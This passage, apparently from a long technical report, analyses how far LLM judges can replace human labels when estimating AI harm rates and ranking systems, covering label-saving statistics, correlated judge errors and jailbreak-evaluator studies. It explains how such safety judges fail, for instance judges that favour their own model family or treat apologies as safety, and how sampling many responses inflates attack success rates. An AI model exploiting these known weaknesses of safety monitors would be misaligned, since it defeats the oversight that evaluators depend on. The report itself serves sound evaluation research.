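For the example judge at 2% prevalence, ρ² is 0.5625 × 0.0196 / 0.0608 = 0.181, so the correlation is 0.43. A hundred random labels used with the judge then give as precise an estimate as 100 / 0.819 = 122 labels without it. At 30% prevalence, the correlation is 0.77, ρ² is 0.592 and a hundred labels with the judge are equivalent to 245 without it.

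### Why rare harm yields so little

At 2% prevalence, only a quarter of flagged outputs are harmful, so uncertainty about which flags are correct accounts for about 62% of the variance in the human labels. Uncertainty about which passed outputs are harmful accounts for another 20%, and the verdicts explain only the other 18%. At 30% prevalence, 87% of flags are correct, and uncertainty about them accounts for just 15% of the variance.

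When harm is rare, reducing false alarms therefore saves more labels than catching more harm. The table includes the looser and stricter cut-offs for the example judge and two hypothetical improvements, all at 2% prevalence.

| Judge | Recall | False positive rate | J | 100 random labels are worth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loose cut-off | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 106 |
| Example judge | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 122 |
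| Strict cut-off | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 149 |
| Example judge, no misses | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 138 |
| Example judge, no false alarms | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 492 |

The strict cut-off saves the most labels of the three, although it misses half of the harm and has the lowest J. A team can use one cut-off to block outputs and another to estimate the harm rate.

A judge can agree closely with human labels without reducing how many are needed. If humans label 2% of outputs harmful, a program that flags a random 2% agrees with them on about 96% of outputs and gives the right harm rate on average, but it saves no labels because its verdicts are unrelated to harm. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that such a judge can exist at any agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%.

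### The factor-of-two theorem

Their main result is that a judge no more accurate than the system it evaluates can at most double the effective number of labels. The result applies when the judge agrees with the reference label at least half the time, but no more often than the system gives an acceptable output. In a safety test, this means that the judge errs at least as often as the system produces harmful output.

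Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that tuned prediction-powered inference is the best unbiased method for a random labelled sample plus any number of separate verdicts. So no unbiased method using such data can multiply the effective number of labels by more than 1 / (1 − ρ²).

The second step shows that ρ² is at most one half. For a judge that does better than guessing, this follows from the confusion table. The premise says that

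misses + false alarms ≥ hits + misses.

The misses cancel, so there are at least as many false alarms as hits, and precision is at most one half. ρ² equals J × (precision + harmless share of passed outputs − 1). J and the harmless share are each at most 1, so ρ² is at most the precision, and therefore at most one half.

The same reasoning gives a quick upper limit for any judge. Combined with the judge's verdicts, 100 random human labels are worth at most 100 / (1 − precision) labels without the judge. At 2% prevalence, the example judge has a precision of 24.6%, so the limit is 133, a little above the actual 122.

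The example judge meets the premise when prevalence is about 5.9% or lower. As a system becomes safer, its harm rate eventually falls below the judge's error rate, and the judge then saves fewer than half the labels.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the saving in human labels for real models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench. The factor was below two, often well below, except when much stronger models judged Llama 2 7B on MMLU. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem doesn't depend on how recent the models are.

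The judge may save even fewer labels if it shares the system's mistakes. Suppose both answer yes-or-no questions, and the judge is wrong on every question the system gets wrong. The judge then gives the same wrong answer as the system and never catches a mistake. With such a judge, 100 human labels are worth at most 112.5.

### Ways around the limit

The theorem doesn't apply when harm is more common than the judge's errors. At 30% prevalence, the example judge errs on 9.5% of outputs, and its verdicts make each human label worth 2.45 labels. For this judge, the factor passes two at a prevalence of about 12.5% and never exceeds about 2.5. A more accurate judge could raise it much further. Dorner and colleagues put the limit at 2/ε for a judge that makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system.

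Scores can carry more information than yes-or-no verdicts. When Llama 3.1 405B judged MMLU answers, using its probabilities instead of its single answer saved more human labels for every model, but the saving stayed below a factor of two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version of the theorem also covers scores, but only for prediction-powered inference, not every unbiased method.

Knowing the example judge's recall and specificity exactly from an outside source would also help. At 2% prevalence, 1,000 random labels and 10,000 verdicts would then be worth about 2,800 labels.

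Finally, the theorem assumes that the team chooses outputs for labelling at random. A team that uses the judge's verdicts to choose which outputs to label can save more labels.

### Thirty-two judges, about two votes

Adding judges raises the correlation less when they make the same errors. Suppose three judges each have the example judge's recall and specificity, and the majority decides. If their errors were independent, the majority would have a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.7%, and at 2% prevalence 100 human labels would be as informative as 274 without judges. If the three always erred together, that figure would stay at 122, the same as with one judge. If half of each judge's misses and half of its false alarms fell on outputs that all three got wrong, it would be 150.

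Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured how much real judges' errors overlap. They gave 32 language models 1,000 items from each of three language tasks in ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels per item. In two of the tasks, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. A different panel of 32 models judged the toxicity of 1,000 online comments from Civil Comments, each with at least 50 human ratings.

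The study measures a panel's value in several ways. "Effective votes" is the number of independent judges the panel is equivalent to, based on how often its members are wrong together. The "error-matched size" is the number of randomly chosen people per item whose votes would match the full human split as closely as the panel's votes do.

| Task | Effective votes of 32 judges | Error-matched size |
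|---|---:|---:|
| MNLI-m (sentence pairs) | 1.97 | 2.30 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.23 | 3.75 |
| αNLI (explanations) | 2.00 | 3.44 |
| Civil Comments (toxicity) | 1.68 | 1.49 |

The panel did worst on toxicity, the task closest to judging harm. But the researchers chose equal numbers of comments from five levels of toxicity, so the set probably contains more disputed comments than ordinary traffic does. The low figure may not hold for mostly harmless outputs.

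Averaging removes only the part of the judges' errors that they don't share. If r is the average correlation between their errors, and the judges' errors vary equally, then

variance of the average error / variance of one judge's error = r + (1 − r) / number of judges.

Adding judges shrinks the second term but doesn't change r. On Civil Comments, 57.1% of the variance remained after averaging all 32 judges, which implies an r of about 0.56. If their errors had been independent, only 3% would have remained. At this r, five judges would leave about 65% of the variance and an unlimited number would leave 56%, so most of the benefit comes from the first few judges.

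The choice of judges matters more than the number. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. Some of these swaps made the panel's errors more diverse and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, even though the new members ranked between 15th and 32nd individually. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so part of the gain may be luck.

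Even with an error-matched size of 1.5, the panel may not be able to replace one or two human raters when estimating a harm rate. Individual raters drawn at random differ from the full human split in both directions, so their errors average out over many comments. A bias shared by the judges doesn't average out, and only human labels can reveal it.

### How to divide the labels

Lee and colleagues give a rule for a team that collects a validation set separately and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction. It divides the labels by true class, not by the judge's verdict. For harm, the rule is

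harmless outputs / harmful outputs ≈ (1 / apparent prevalence − 1) × √(false positive rate / miss rate).

A rare class needs fewer labels because an error in its measured rate has less effect on the corrected estimate. A class the judge often gets wrong needs more labels. The team can estimate the two error rates from a pilot of about ten outputs per class.

For the example judge at 2% prevalence, the ratio is 14.4 × 0.5 = 7.2, so 200 labels would cover about 176 harmless outputs and 24 harmful ones. With 10,000 judged outputs, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for an equal split. The rule assumes that the judge's recall and specificity are close to 1, so that its apparent prevalence is close to the true one. Here the apparent prevalence is more than three times the true prevalence, and the best ratio is about 27 to 1. But the standard error at that ratio would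 be 2.1 points, only slightly lower than with the simpler rule.

The rule is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows an output's true class before labelling it. Finding 24 harmful outputs by random sampling would take about 1,200 labels, so the rule suits teams that already have harmful outputs similar to the ones they want to measure.

A team starting from nothing may be better off without this correction. Lee and colleagues show that, if a judge's recall and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85 before the corrected rate can be more precise than an estimate from the same number of random human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot answers. With the example judge at 2% prevalence, a hundred random labels used for this correction give only as much precision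 as 22 used alone. At 30% prevalence, they give as much as 145.

Dividing labels by the judge's verdict is more practical, because the team knows every verdict in advance. Neyman allocation between flagged and passed outputs multiplies the labels by

1 / [√(recall × false positive rate) + √(miss rate × specificity)]².

For the example judge, this is 1 / (0.200 + 0.436)² = 2.47. Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula, so a hundred labels are worth 247 at 2% or 30%. At 30%, this is barely more than the 245 from a random sample. At 2%, it doubles the value of the judge, because 94% of the labels in a random sample go to outputs that the judge passed.

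### A budget for one harm rate

Suppose a team expects a harm rate of about 2% and wants to estimate it to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. The standard error must then be 0.5 / 1.96 = 0.255 percentage points. The example judge has labelled 100,000 outputs, and each human label takes two minutes.

| Plan | Human labels | Hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random sample, no judge | 3,010 | 100 |
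| Random sample with tuned prediction-powered inference | 2,480 | 83 |
| Half flagged outputs, half passed outputs | 1,395 | 46 |
| Neyman allocation between flagged and passed outputs | 1,225 | 41 |

Under the last plan, the team labels about 385 flagged outputs and 840 passed ones. It should find about 95 harmful outputs in the first group and three or four in the second. If it finds exactly 95 and four, the estimate is

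6.5% × 95/385 + 93.5% × 4/840 = 1.6% + 0.4% = 2.0%.

The budget depends on guesses about the judge. If 1% of passed outputs were harmful instead of 0.43%, the same labels would give a margin of about 0.7 points. A pilot can reveal a large error in these guesses, but 200 passed outputs would contain only one or two harmful ones even at the higher rate, so the team should keep some labels in reserve.

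It should also budget for experts to check every "harmful" label. If labellers wrongly mark 2% of harmless outputs as harmful, this adds about 120 reviews, but the total is still far below the 3,010 labels needed without a judge.

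## When can a judge that errs on single outputs still rank systems correctly?

A team that only wants to know which of two systems is safer doesn't need their true harm rates, so it may not need to correct the judge's errors at all. If the judge has the same recall and specificity on both systems, its false positive rate cancels in the difference between the two measured harm rates, which leaves

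measured difference = J × true difference.

This is why the example judge ranked systems with harm rates of 2% and 4% correctly, even though it reported rates of 6.5% and 8.0%. With enough outputs, the order would be right for any J above zero, even 0.1. If J were zero, every system would get the same rate, and if J were negative, the judge would rank them backwards. This applies to each pair of systems, so it holds for a ranking of any length.

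The true gap is also easier to estimate than either harm rate. Assuming a specificity of 0.94 instead of 0.95 lowered the corrected harm rate from 2% to 0.7%, but it would change the estimated gap only from 2 points to 1.5 / 0.74 = 2.03 points.

The judge's errors add random variation. With perfect labels, about 390 outputs from each system would give a 95% chance of ranking the 2% system ahead of the 4% one. With the example judge, the team needs about 1,600 from each for the same chance. These figures assume independent outputs, and somewhat fewer may be enough if both systems answer the same prompts.

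All of this depends on the judge having equal error rates across systems, since a one-point difference in specificity can reverse the order of two systems.

### Which judge separates systems best?

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by J, which determines the size of the measured gap between two systems but not the random variation around it. For systems with harm rates near 8%, their stricter judge (J 0.61) and their lenient one (J 0.49) rank almost equally well, but the lenient one does better when harm is rarer. If two systems have harm rates of 1% and 2%, the stricter judge reports 15.1% and 15.7%, and the lenient one reports 8.0% and 8.5%. The stricter judge's gap is slightly larger, but its many false alarms make both figures noisier. The table gives the number of outputs per system needed for a 95% chance of ranking the two correctly.

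| True harm rates | Perfect labels | Stricter judge (J 0.61) | Lenient judge (J 0.49) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% and 2% | 800 | 18,700 | 17,000 |
| 30% and 31% | 11,500 | 31,900 | 39,100 |

The lenient judge is therefore slightly better for the two safer systems, despite its lower J. The stricter judge is better above a harm rate of about 7%.

For two systems with similar harm rates, using the judge multiplies the number of outputs needed to tell them apart by 1/ρ², where ρ is the Matthews correlation at the systems' own prevalence. ρ also determines how many human labels a judge can save. Choosing the cut-off with the highest J can therefore increase the number of outputs needed when harm is rare. To separate harm rates of 2% and 4%, the example judge needs about 1,600 outputs from each system at its middle cut-off, where J is highest at 0.75, but only about 1,070 at the strict cut-off,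 where J is 0.495.

A team can measure recall and specificity on any validation set with enough harmful and harmless cases, then calculate ρ for the harm rates it expects. J is the better guide if harm is common. A high J also makes unequal errors somewhat less likely to reverse a ranking, because it widens the measured gap between systems.

Collot and colleagues support their recommendation with a simulation of 100,000 scenarios. Each scenario had three judges and five systems, with true harm rates between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one that ordered the most pairs of systems correctly. They then checked how often choosing a judge by each statistic, calculated on a separate labelled set, led to that best judge. In the table, macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores.

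| Statistic used to choose the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Part of this advantage comes from unrealistic judges that few teams would be choosing between. The simulation drew recall and the false positive rate independently from 0 to 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing and ranked systems backwards. Selecting judges by balanced accuracy is a good way to reject these, while selecting by accuracy can favor them. For example, at a prevalence of 10%, a judge that flags 5% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones has an accuracy of 81.5%. A judge that flags 80% of harmful outputs and 30% of harmless ones has an accuracy of only 71%, but it ranks systems correctly and the first judge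 does not.

The average harm rate in the simulation was also about 25%, far above the range where a high J can mislead. The results are good evidence against choosing a judge by accuracy or F1, but they don't show that J is better than the Matthews correlation, which the simulation didn't include. The sample sizes are also unclear, because the main text gives 200 outputs per system and 800 labels for testing the judges, while the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results. In further simulations, labelling more than about 1,000 to 2,000 outputs hardly improved the choice of judge.

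### Measuring how far two rankings agree

To test a judge's ranking, researchers compare it with a ranking based on human labels. Kendall's tau counts the pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 when the rankings agree on the order of half of the pairs. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a judge that reverses two pairs has a tau of (34 − 2) / 36 = 0.89. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. It penalises one system far out of place more heavily than a swap of two neighbours, which lowers rho from 1 to 0.98 when there are nine systems.

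Both statistics depend only on the order of the judge's scores, not on whether the scores are right. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should validate judges on rankings directly, because the usual checks on single responses ignore which system produced each one. It gives the example of a judge's bias for or against particular systems, which such checks can overlook.

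### Rankings that were better than the verdicts

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, found that a judge can agree relatively poorly with people on single answers and still rank systems almost as people do. Thirteen judges marked nine language models' answers to 400 trivia questions. The task was chosen to be easy to agree on, and the human labellers almost always agreed. One judge was a simple rule that marks an answer correct if it contains a reference answer. Its Scott's pi with the human labels was only 0.64, and that of Mistral 7B, a small language model, was 0.66, while the best judges scored in the high 0.80s. But the rule's ranking of the nine models had a rho of 0.99 with the human ranking, and Mistral's had 0.98, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's and higher than those of the better Llama judges.

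Thakur and colleagues attribute this to biases that are consistent across models, which fits the equation for the measured difference. The models also ranged widely in ability, from the smallest Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, which made them easier to rank.

Judges can also rank systems correctly for a different reason. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gave judges two models' solutions to a math problem and asked which were correct. The best judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was right on 61% to 90% of problems, depending on the dataset. Yet for every pair of models tested, every large judge chose the better model's answers more often than the weaker model's. Judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so for over 90% of pairs.

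These judges had different error rates for different models. When only the weaker model had the right answer, they often recognised it less than 20% of the time. They apparently favoured the stronger model's style, since Stephan and colleagues could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from word choice or grammatical patterns alone. This bias helped the ranking because the model with the more convincing style was also right more often. A model with a more persuasive style isn't necessarily safer, so the same kind of bias could just as easily make a harm ranking worse.

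The closest test on harm comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced StrongREJECT, the judge that screened the outputs for *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The researchers applied 17 attack methods, known as jailbreaks, to four language models. Five people rated each of 1,361 responses for how far it gave the attacker what the request asked for, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and took the median. They then compared nine automatic judges with these ratings, and the judges' rankings of the attacks on one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the human ranking. The table shows seven of the nine judges.

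| Judge | Average overestimate | Average error per response | Rho with human ranking of attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's scoring prompt | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI moderation API | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, small fine-tuned model | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
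| StrongREJECT, prompted model | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

Here, the judges with poor verdicts also produced poor rankings. The search for refusal phrases, which counts anything except an explicit refusal as a success, tended to rank the attacks in reverse order. Souly and colleagues found that attacks that stop a model from refusing also tend to make its answers less coherent and less useful, which likely explains the reversal. The search therefore raises more false alarms for the attacks that best prevent refusals, so its error rates are not equal across attacks.

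A low average error can be misleading. The moderation API's average error is slightly lower than that of PAIR's prompt, mainly because the API gives most responses a low score and most of them were harmless. On the responses that people rated above zero, its average error was 0.76. Among the three best judges, the prompted version of StrongREJECT had the lowest error per response (0.077, against 0.084 for the fine-tuned version), but the fine-tuned version produced the best ranking.

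That last difference may well be due to chance. The 1,361 responses come to about 20 for each combination of attack and model, and the researchers noticed early on that few of the attacks worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so many of the 17 were probably about equally effective. The large differences in the table are more reliable. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a newer comparison of six judges, also found that StrongREJECT agreed well with human labels on two datasets. StrongREJECT ranked these 17 attacks well, but it may not do so for attacks such as Best-of-N, where false alarms accumulate over thousands of outputs.

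### A preregistered test

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested whether judges can disagree with people on single items and still rank systems well. The idea came partly from Gera and colleagues, who compared 48 judge set-ups with a human leaderboard and found that judges that do well on verdicts don't always do well on rankings. Han and Kim registered a prediction in advance that, across judges, the median kappa for single items would be below 0.6 and the median tau for rankings would be above 0.8.

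The study used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena between answers from nine systems, each with one user's vote. Five language models judged each comparison twice, with the answers in both orders, and a judge's verdict counted as a tie if its choice changed. The study concerns which answer people prefer, not which is harmful, but the logic is similar. If a judge agrees with the voters at the same rate q on every comparison, it multiplies differences in win rates by 2q − 1, which plays the role of J.

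| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with human ranking | Pairs of systems reversed, out of 36 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The median kappa was 0.22, as low as predicted, but the prediction failed because the median tau was only 0.67. Two judges with a kappa of 0.30 or less still produced good rankings. A judge with low agreement on verdicts may therefore rank systems well or poorly.

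The kappas understate the judges' quality. Each vote came from a single user, who may have had unusual taste. The judges also declared ties in 12% to 22% of cases, and each of these counts as a disagreement because the researchers removed the comparisons that users had called ties. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its result may reflect that setting more than the model.

More verdicts helped only when the judge favored the same system as the human votes. The human votes showed a clear winner in 23 pairs of systems. For 22 of these pairs, 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough to identify the winner reliably, whereas eight of the pairs needed 50 or more human votes. Even with 100 verdicts per pair, Opus failed to identify the winner reliably in eight pairs and Luna failed in 16. In those pairs, the judge either favored the other system or had a preference too weak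 to detect.

Nine systems are too few for tau to show whether a judge's errors are random. Han and Kim simulated judges with the same rates of agreement and ties as the real ones but with randomly placed errors, and each real judge's tau fell within the simulated range. A breakdown by company did reveal systematic errors, with the judges favouring some companies' systems more than the voters did.

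A team without human labels might check its ranking with a second judge from another company. In the study, this helped only by filtering out Luna's mistakes. Luna found a clear winner for 14 of the 23 pairs and was right on seven. Requiring Haiku to agree left eight conclusions, seven of them right, and no conclusion for the other 15 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 winners and made the same mistake, so combining them didn't help. The majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78, lower than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone.

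### Why a high tau says little about close systems

Tau gives every pair of systems the same weight, including pairs that almost any judge would rank correctly. Suppose a safety benchmark covers ten systems. Seven have harm rates spread between 10% and 50%, and the three safest are all near 2%. A judge that ranks the three safest in reverse order but gets everything else right ranks 42 of the 45 pairs correctly. Its tau is 0.87 across all ten systems but −1 among the three safest, which is the relevant value for a developer choosing among those three.

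Systems with similar harm rates are much harder to rank, partly because they require many more outputs. With the example judge, separating harm rates of 2% and 4% takes about 1,600 outputs per system, but separating 2% from 2.2% takes about 148,000. A slight difference in the judge's error rates between the two systems can also outweigh a gap this small, however many outputs the team collects, though it would not change the ranking if the harm rates were far apart.

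Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, criticize search engine research for often reporting a high Kendall's tau across dozens of very different systems, when practitioners usually compare a few good ones. They built six artificial search rankings from human relevance labels, one perfect and five with a few deliberate mistakes. All differences between the six were statistically significant according to the human labels. As judges, three versions of Google's Gemini each reversed three of the 15 pairs on one dataset (a tau of 0.60) and one of the 15 on another (0.87).

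Adding eight real search systems lowered tau to between 0.03 and 0.14, because the judges strongly favoured systems that used language models. So a wider range of systems raises tau only if the judge doesn't favour one type of system over another. These results concern document relevance and use older judges, but tau's dependence on the choice of systems follows from how it is calculated, so it applies to harm as well.

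Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, likewise object that judges are usually tested under different conditions from those in model development, and they test judges on systems closer in ability. A team that wants to use a harm judge to compare two versions of one model should test it on versions that are about as similar to each other, and report how many close pairs the judge ordered correctly alongside the overall tau.

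### Scores with three or more levels

The argument for equal error rates works for yes-or-no verdicts but can fail for graded scores. Suppose harmless outputs score 0, borderline ones 1 and harmful ones 2. The first system's outputs are 40% borderline and 60% harmless, so its true average is 0.40. The second system's are 15% harmful and 85% harmless, so its true average is 0.30. A judge scores harmless and harmful outputs correctly but gives half of the borderline ones a 0. Its error rate at each level of harm doesn't depend on which system produced the output, yet its scores average 0.20 for the first system and 0.30 for the second, which reverses their order.

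A two-level scale has only one step, and the judge shrinks it by the same factor for every system. A three-level scale has two steps, and this judge shrinks the lower one to 0.5 and stretches the upper one to 1.5, so it can reverse the ranking of systems that differ in their mix of borderline and harmful outputs.

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs: A Simplex Perspective* that this problem is general. They represent each system by a point that shows how often the judge gives each score. With two score levels, the points lie on a line segment. One end represents outputs that truly deserve the low score, and the other represents outputs that truly deserve the high score. The order of the points along the segment is the true order of the systems, even if nobody knows where the ends are. With three levels, the points lie inside a triangle with unknown corners, and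 different triangles can fit the same points but imply different orders. The true order of some systems then can't be recovered from the judge's scores without some outside knowledge of its errors, even with unlimited outputs.

Merging the levels into a yes-or-no verdict doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If a judge flags every harmful output, 40% of borderline ones and no harmless ones, it reports a harm rate of 16% for the first system, which produces nothing fully harmful, and 15% for the second. The judge treats each kind of output the same way for both systems, but the systems produce different mixtures, so its specificity is 0.84 on the first and 1 on the second.

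When a judge's errors differ between systems, the effect on the ranking depends on how close the systems are. Vossler and colleagues developed a Bayesian method that estimates a ranking while allowing for such differences. They loosened the assumption of equal errors step by step on five datasets. On three, the ranking hardly changed, with a correlation above 0.95 between the strictest and loosest assumptions. The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of mathematical problems scored on three levels, where the systems' scores were tightly clustered. It fell to 0.77 on MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice exam with answers marked right or wrong, so two-level scoring did not guarantee a stable ranking.

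Ordinary confidence intervals leave out this kind of uncertainty. On MMLU Pro, 95% bootstrap intervals for the ranks of 19 models contained the true rank 47% of the time. The Bayesian intervals always contained it, partly because they were wider. A team without human labels can use the Bayesian approach to check whether its ranking depends on the assumption of equal errors. If loosening that assumption changes which system ranks safest, the team needs human labels for the systems affected.

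## When does a judge with good agreement rank systems wrongly?

Suppose that system A gives harmful outputs 2% of the time and system B 3% of the time. The judge catches 80% of the harmful outputs from both. Its specificity is 0.95 on A's outputs and 0.97 on B's, perhaps because B refuses in plainer language. The judge then reports

harm rate of A = 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.5%,

harm rate of B = 0.80 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 0.97 = 5.3%.

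B looks safer than A in the judge's verdicts, even though it produces 50% more harm. Agreement with the human labels doesn't reveal this error, because it is high for both systems (94.7% for A and 96.5% for B).

If the judge had the same error rates on both systems, it would rank them correctly. Here, a specificity of 0.958 on B's outputs would already have been enough to put B ahead. Testing more outputs doesn't fix the ranking. With 10,000 outputs from each system, the 95% interval for the difference in flagged shares runs from 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points, so the wrong ranking would look statistically significant.

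Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, writes the problem as

measured difference = true difference + difference in signed error.

The signed error in a system's measured harm rate is the share of its outputs that the judge wrongly flags minus the share that it wrongly passes. This is 4.9% − 0.4% = 4.5% for A and 2.9% − 0.6% = 2.3% for B. B's true harm rate is 1.0 point higher than A's, but its measured rate is 1.2 points lower (1.0 + 2.3 − 4.5 = −1.2). Agreement does not determine the signed error, because it depends on the sum of false alarms and misses rather than the difference between them.

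Some researchers check a ranking by flipping verdicts at random, but this can't detect differential error, because flips that ignore which model wrote a response mostly shrink the gaps between models. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety test covering several countries, ran 1,000 rounds of random flips and found the model rankings largely unchanged, with average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. The paper acknowledges that this result doesn't rule out systematic bias.

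### When are two attack success rates comparable?

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of two rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing, and measurement validity means that each rate measures its quantity accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would lack conceptual coherence, no matter how many patients it enrolled.

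A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B reported a success rate of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, but the two rates were measured differently. The GCG rate came from one response per request. For Generation Exploitation, a scoring model picked the most promising of 392 responses per request. If each response independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%. The two rates therefore don't show which attack is more effective, even if the judge is perfect.

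Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much the counting matters by sending plain requests, with no attack, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, and false alarms may have inflated both. Still, a new attack that uses many responses per request should have to beat repeating the plain request.

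The requests can also make a measurement invalid. That earlier study included ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's usage policy and concluded that complying with one would clearly break the policy, complying with seven arguably would, and complying with the other two clearly would not. A judge that counts compliance as harm would make a model look unsafe for answering harmless questions.

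Finally, the judge can make equally safe systems look different. In their example, two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Its verdicts give a rate of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply a recall of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. Youden's J is 0.60 for both, so comparing the judge's accuracy or J across the two systems wouldn't reveal the problem.

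Chouldechova and colleagues also cite real cases. The developers of one attack noticed that their judges often mistook a safe reply typical of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Their rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. The two judges rank the models in opposite orders, so at least one ranking must be wrong, but the scores alone can't show which.

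### Does output length matter?

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a finding by HarmBench's developers that measured attack success falls as models write longer responses. They suspect that the judge causes the drop, because adding text to a harmful response rarely makes it harmless.

Length can also cause false alarms. *TRACE* (2026) presents a detector that monitors a response as the model writes it. On one dataset, most of its false alarms and most of a competing detector's were on the longest fifth of the safe responses. Such detectors check a response repeatedly, so a longer one gives them more chances to err. A judge that reads the finished response once doesn't have this particular problem.

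Length seems to have little effect on the harm scores of finished refusals. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 between length and harm score among 998 refusals of 6 to 95 words, so length accounts for only about 4% of the variation in scores. The content of the extra words probably matters more than their number. In the *SARSteer* audit, for example, every false alarm was a refusal followed by harmless discussion of the topic.

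### Do judges favour their own family?

There is strong evidence that language models favour their own answers when judging general quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and all eight placed their own higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. A grading rubric didn't remove the preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges also gave higher scores to other models in their own families, though Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers. Even a small bias can change a ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by only 0.02 in score, about the size of the bias.

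A judge that scores its own model family highly may be right, because that family may give better answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses earlier work showing that a simple difference in scores can reflect both bias and quality. Comparing several judges' rankings of the same answer, as the medical study did, reduces this problem.

Two studies of harm found no clear sign that judges favour models from their own family. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, individual judges didn't consistently report lower failure rates for their own families. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots acting as mental-health counsellors, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite agreed on whether a reply was harmful about 60% of the time for replies from GPT-3.5 and 62% for those from Gemini 2.5. The paper argues that this is evidence against favouritism because a biased GPT judge would agree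 with Gemini more often about GPT's replies. But if GPT-4o mini were lenient towards GPT-3.5 and Gemini were not, the two judges would probably agree less often about GPT-3.5's replies. Comparing the share of replies each judge flags as harmful in each family would be a better test.

A team can avoid the question of whether a judge favors its own company's models by using a judge from a company with no models in the comparison, as *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* did. Such a judge can still prefer one system's style to another's.

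### An apology can look like safety

Refusals often begin with an apology, so a judge may learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this with 11 language models from five families as judges. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, child sexual abuse material, self-harm, toxicity and sexually explicit content. Three people compared each of 2,303 pairs of responses for safety. Depending on the model, the judges agreed with the human majority 62% to 71% of the time.

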